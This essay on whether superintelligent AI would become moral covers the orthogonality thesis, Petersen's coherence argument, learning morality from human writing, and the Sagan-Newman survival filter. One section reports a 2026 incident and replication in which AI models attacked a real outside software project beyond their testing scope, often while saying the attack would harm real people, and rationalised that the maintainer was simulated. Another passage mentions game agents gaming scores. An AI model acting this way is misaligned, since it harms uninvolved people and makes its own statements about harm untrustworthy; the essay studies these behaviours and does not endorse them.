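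Followers of Immanuel Kant think Hume misunderstood reason. They argue that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so a rational agent's desires should change as it learns, and all rational agents should eventually agree. If greater intelligence makes an agent more rational in this sense, a superintelligence might become more moral as its intelligence grew.

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) recounts an example from Derek Parfit that seems to support the Kantians. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he has no false beliefs. If his preference is irrational, then final goals can be irrational, and perhaps turning people into paperclips is an irrational goal too. Bostrom replies that this man could still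 be perfectly good at getting what he wants, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a person called Hortense who doesn't care about pain she will feel on future Tuesdays. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when Tuesday comes, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen infers that a strange enough goal can make an agent bad at planning, so the line between irrational goals and poor planning isn't sharp.

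The pi agent doesn't have this problem, because it wants digits every day of the week. Petersen also mentions Allan Gibbard's objection that a tyrant like the Roman emperor Caligula could be fully consistent while aiming only to cause as much suffering as possible. Requiring consistency wouldn't rule out that tyrant's preferences, even if it rules out Hortense's.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post about a philosophy paper, reconstructs the case for catastrophe from the orthogonality thesis and the claim that a superintelligence would be beyond human control. Dung discusses Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's reply that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung agrees that it could ask, but thinks it might have no motive to act on the answer.

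Even if intelligence and morality can be separated in principle, they might be hard to separate in practice. Dung cites Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If he is right, training might rarely produce one ability without the other.

Dung answers that an AI could acquire moral abilities without moral goals. Developers can already train a system to maximize almost any score, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by circling endlessly instead of playing as intended. But nobody knows whether a system could become superintelligent while pursuing such a simple score, so this evidence supports the orthogonality thesis but doesn't settle it.

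### Protecting a goal and working one out

Suppose the pi agent finds a proof that destroying peaceful rivals is wrong. It could rewrite itself to care about this, but it would judge the rewrite by its present goal. If sparing its rivals meant computing 1% fewer digits, the agent would refuse the rewrite unless it also brought something useful, such as a rival's trust.

People sometimes change their deepest goals after reflection, but Dung suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like the human drives to eat and breathe, which people don't give up because of a good argument.

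An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to learn more about it before acting. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a peaceful rival's survival doesn't matter to its goal, and a 20% chance that it matters a great deal. Destroying the rival would gain it 10 units of value in the first case and lose it 100 in the second. Its expected utility from destroying the rival at once is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so leaving the rival alone is better. If it could settle the question first by giving up 1 unit, it would destroy the rival only if it learned that the rival didn't matter, and its expected utility would rise to 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. An agent that was already certain the rival didn't matter would give up nothing to find out.

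The forum post *A testable approach to AI value alignment* imagines a superintelligence that arrives in the 1800s and permits slavery because people align it with their values. The post argues that if a goal describes something discoverable, reasoning and investigation might lead different agents to the same values. An AI built to do whatever its makers approved of in 1800 might permit slavery forever, whereas one built to do what is right might come to oppose it. The second AI could change its view without giving up its final goal, so it would have no reason to resist learning that slavery is wrong. But Hume could accept this example, because the AI wanted to do right from the start.

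Petersen argues that many superintelligences could become moral even if nobody gave them a desire to be moral. Most goals are too complicated to write out in advance. "Make paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips in a simulated world, so an AI with this goal must learn what it means. But learning requires a standard of success, and any goal that served as the standard would seem to be the real final goal.

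Petersen's solution is for the AI to look for coherence by adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together, treating none of them as beyond revision. To make coherent plans, it must take account of its future selves. Software can be copied and changed so easily that there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the AI's designers, whose purposes help explain its own. It would guess why people wanted paperclips, and make useful ones. Since the designers' goals are entangled with other people's, it would try to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

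The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the move from successors to designers. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay for a contest about AI risk, points out that evolution shaped people by selecting for reproduction, yet most of us would refuse a treatment that made us want to spread our genes as widely as possible. Knowing where our desires came from doesn't make us adopt evolution's "goal". Petersen could answer that evolution, unlike a designer, never intended anything. But people also reject goals their parents intended for them.

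Even if the step works, it may not protect rivals. A paperclip AI might come to respect the people who built it, and through them the rest of humanity, but an AI from another galaxy would share no designers with it. Petersen would have to show that the coherent goal includes beings with no such connection.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because the argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. Five independent claims, each 79% likely, would have about the same chance of all being true. Petersen also accepts that an AI with a simple goal might not need to learn that goal. The pi agent may be such an AI, since mathematicians can define the digits of pi exactly. It would still have to decide what counts as having calculated a digit, but that question seems unlikely to lead it to ethics.

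Observers might not be able to tell what an agent had learned. In a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen lists working out a system's values from its physical or computational structure among the unsolved problems. An AI that spared a rival because it thought killing was wrong might look the same as one that was waiting until it was more likely to win.

### Learning morality from human writing

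Unlike the pi agent, which starts with a bare goal, present AIs learn from human writing, in which people often condemn the atrocities they describe. An AI might therefore absorb the condemnation along with the facts, without having to discover any moral truths.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, says he can't accept what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, because he believes that knowledge and education tend to make people morally better. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it usually takes effort to separate intelligence and goals that far.

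Education doesn't guarantee moral behavior, though. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. Aaronson's view could still be right about most people, but a tendency is less reassuring when one agent may decide the fate of all its rivals.

*What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026), an essay in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, compares how language models learn with Adam Smith's 1759 theory of morality. Smith thought that people learn how to behave by seeing how others judge them. Eventually they imagine an "impartial spectator" who knows their intentions and has no stake in the outcome, and they judge themselves as this spectator would. Language models also learn from many examples of human judgement, first in text and then in the feedback people give on their answers. The essay questions whether two thousand years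 of moral philosophy offer much support for the idea that the more intelligent must crush the less intelligent.

The essay concedes that a system trained on human approval learns to win praise rather than to deserve it. It answers that people begin this way too, and that developers have started training models to judge themselves by stated principles. However, Smith's theory also relies on sympathy. Someone who has broken a wrist can begin to imagine what it is like to lose a hand, but machines have no such experience. The essay describes them as having "the judge without the court", because they know the rules of morality but lack the motivation behind them.

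Human writing also contains contradictory advice. Rome honoured Scipio Aemilianus, the general who destroyed Carthage, with a triumph, or victory procession. Polybius reported that Scipio wept as the city burned and quoted Homer on the fall of Troy, because he feared that Rome would suffer the same fate. A model trained on these texts can learn to write like Cato demanding the city's destruction, like a Greek critic of Rome, or like a general who grieves over a city and destroys it anyway. Later training has to determine which attitude guides its actions. Touchent's experiment showed that models trained on human writing can differ greatly in how they treat a helpless rival.

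The condemnation may also be too narrow to protect rivals that aren't human. Historians and survivors have written a great deal about the murder of people, but hardly anyone has mourned a deleted program, and many popular stories celebrate the destruction of alien invaders.

An AI could imitate human cruelty as well as human kindness. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* compares a random superintelligence, which has a 99% chance of wiping out humanity and a 1% chance of helping it prosper, with one trained on human writing. The trained one has a 90% chance of supporting human survival, a 9% chance of causing extinction, and a 1% chance of making people suffer. The essay says it is unclear which is preferable. If extinction counts as 0, a good future as 1 and a future of suffering as −x, the random AI has an expected value of 0.01 and the trained one has 0.90 − 0.01x. The trained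 AI is better unless the suffering is more than 89 times as bad as the good future is good. These probabilities are invented, but they show that even a small risk of cruelty can outweigh a much higher chance of a good future if the cruelty is severe enough.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

An incident in July 2026 let researchers compare what a model says about harm with what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting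 incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with its usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They let the model continue its task and separately asked it about the attack.

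With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Six of the seven models, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it suspected it was being tested. The result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

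This looks like Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation, but some models may instead have failed to use what they knew, as a person absorbed in a task might. In the runs where a model attacked, it explicitly considered harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. A superintelligence could probably correct that kind of lapse, but greater intelligence would give a model no obvious reason to stop if it considered the harm and didn't care.

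The models also made excuses. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. Random errors would go in both directions, so they suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model looks for reasons to think its plan is acceptable. An AI that reasons this way could agree that destroying peaceful rivals is wrong and then persuade itself that each rival it met was dangerous.

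A direct order worked much better than information about harm. When the researchers added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That is encouraging for people who can give an AI orders, but a superintelligence that answered to nobody would have to decide on its own not to attack.

### Whether survivors have learned restraint

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman proposed that a civilisation that develops weapons powerful enough to destroy itself must quickly control its aggression or die. Those that last long enough to travel between the stars should therefore be the ones that learned to live with their rivals. In *Pale blue dot*, Sagan (1994) described the survivors as civilisations that "place limits on what may and what must not be done".

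An invented example shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose 1,000 civilisations develop such weapons, half of them restrained and half aggressive. If 80% of the restrained ones and 10% of the aggressive ones survive, 400 restrained and 50 aggressive civilisations remain. Anyone who met a survivor could then be 89% sure that it was restrained, even if they couldn't communicate with it.

The argument depends on aggression leading to mutual destruction. But one agent might remove every rival before any could retaliate. Suppose this happens in 200 of the 500 aggressive civilisations, and the winners all survive. If 10% of the other 300 survive too, there are 230 aggressive survivors, and the restrained share falls to 63%. A superintelligence with a long enough lead could be one of these winners. Its own aggression would never have endangered it, and its experience would be evidence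 that eliminating rivals works.

Aggressive survivors may also spread further. If each of them settles ten star systems and each restrained civilisation keeps to one, restrained civilisations will hold 15% of the settled systems. Newman and Sagan suggested that advanced cultures would stop their populations from growing. In *Xenology*, Brin dismisses this as an excuse for why nobody has visited us. An AI that wants as many digits as possible also seems less likely to stop growing than a species whose members can decide to have fewer children.

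Critics have also questioned why the argument appeals to people. One, writing in Cato Unbound, thinks Sagan's moral and political motives were clear, since the argument is also a warning that humans must grow up or die in a nuclear winter. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, complain more generally that many writers on contact assume a scenario based on their own hopes and fears. A hopeful motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but we have no surviving civilisations other than our own to test it on.

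Even the restrained survivors may not have learned a moral lesson. Sagan wrote that the civilisations that perish are "not so lucky or so prudent", which implies that some of the survivors were merely lucky. Prudence may not protect the weak. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war once both had nuclear weapons, but the United States still fought in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. A civilisation could survive for a million years by never attacking anyone who could hit back, and still destroy a weaker neighbour.
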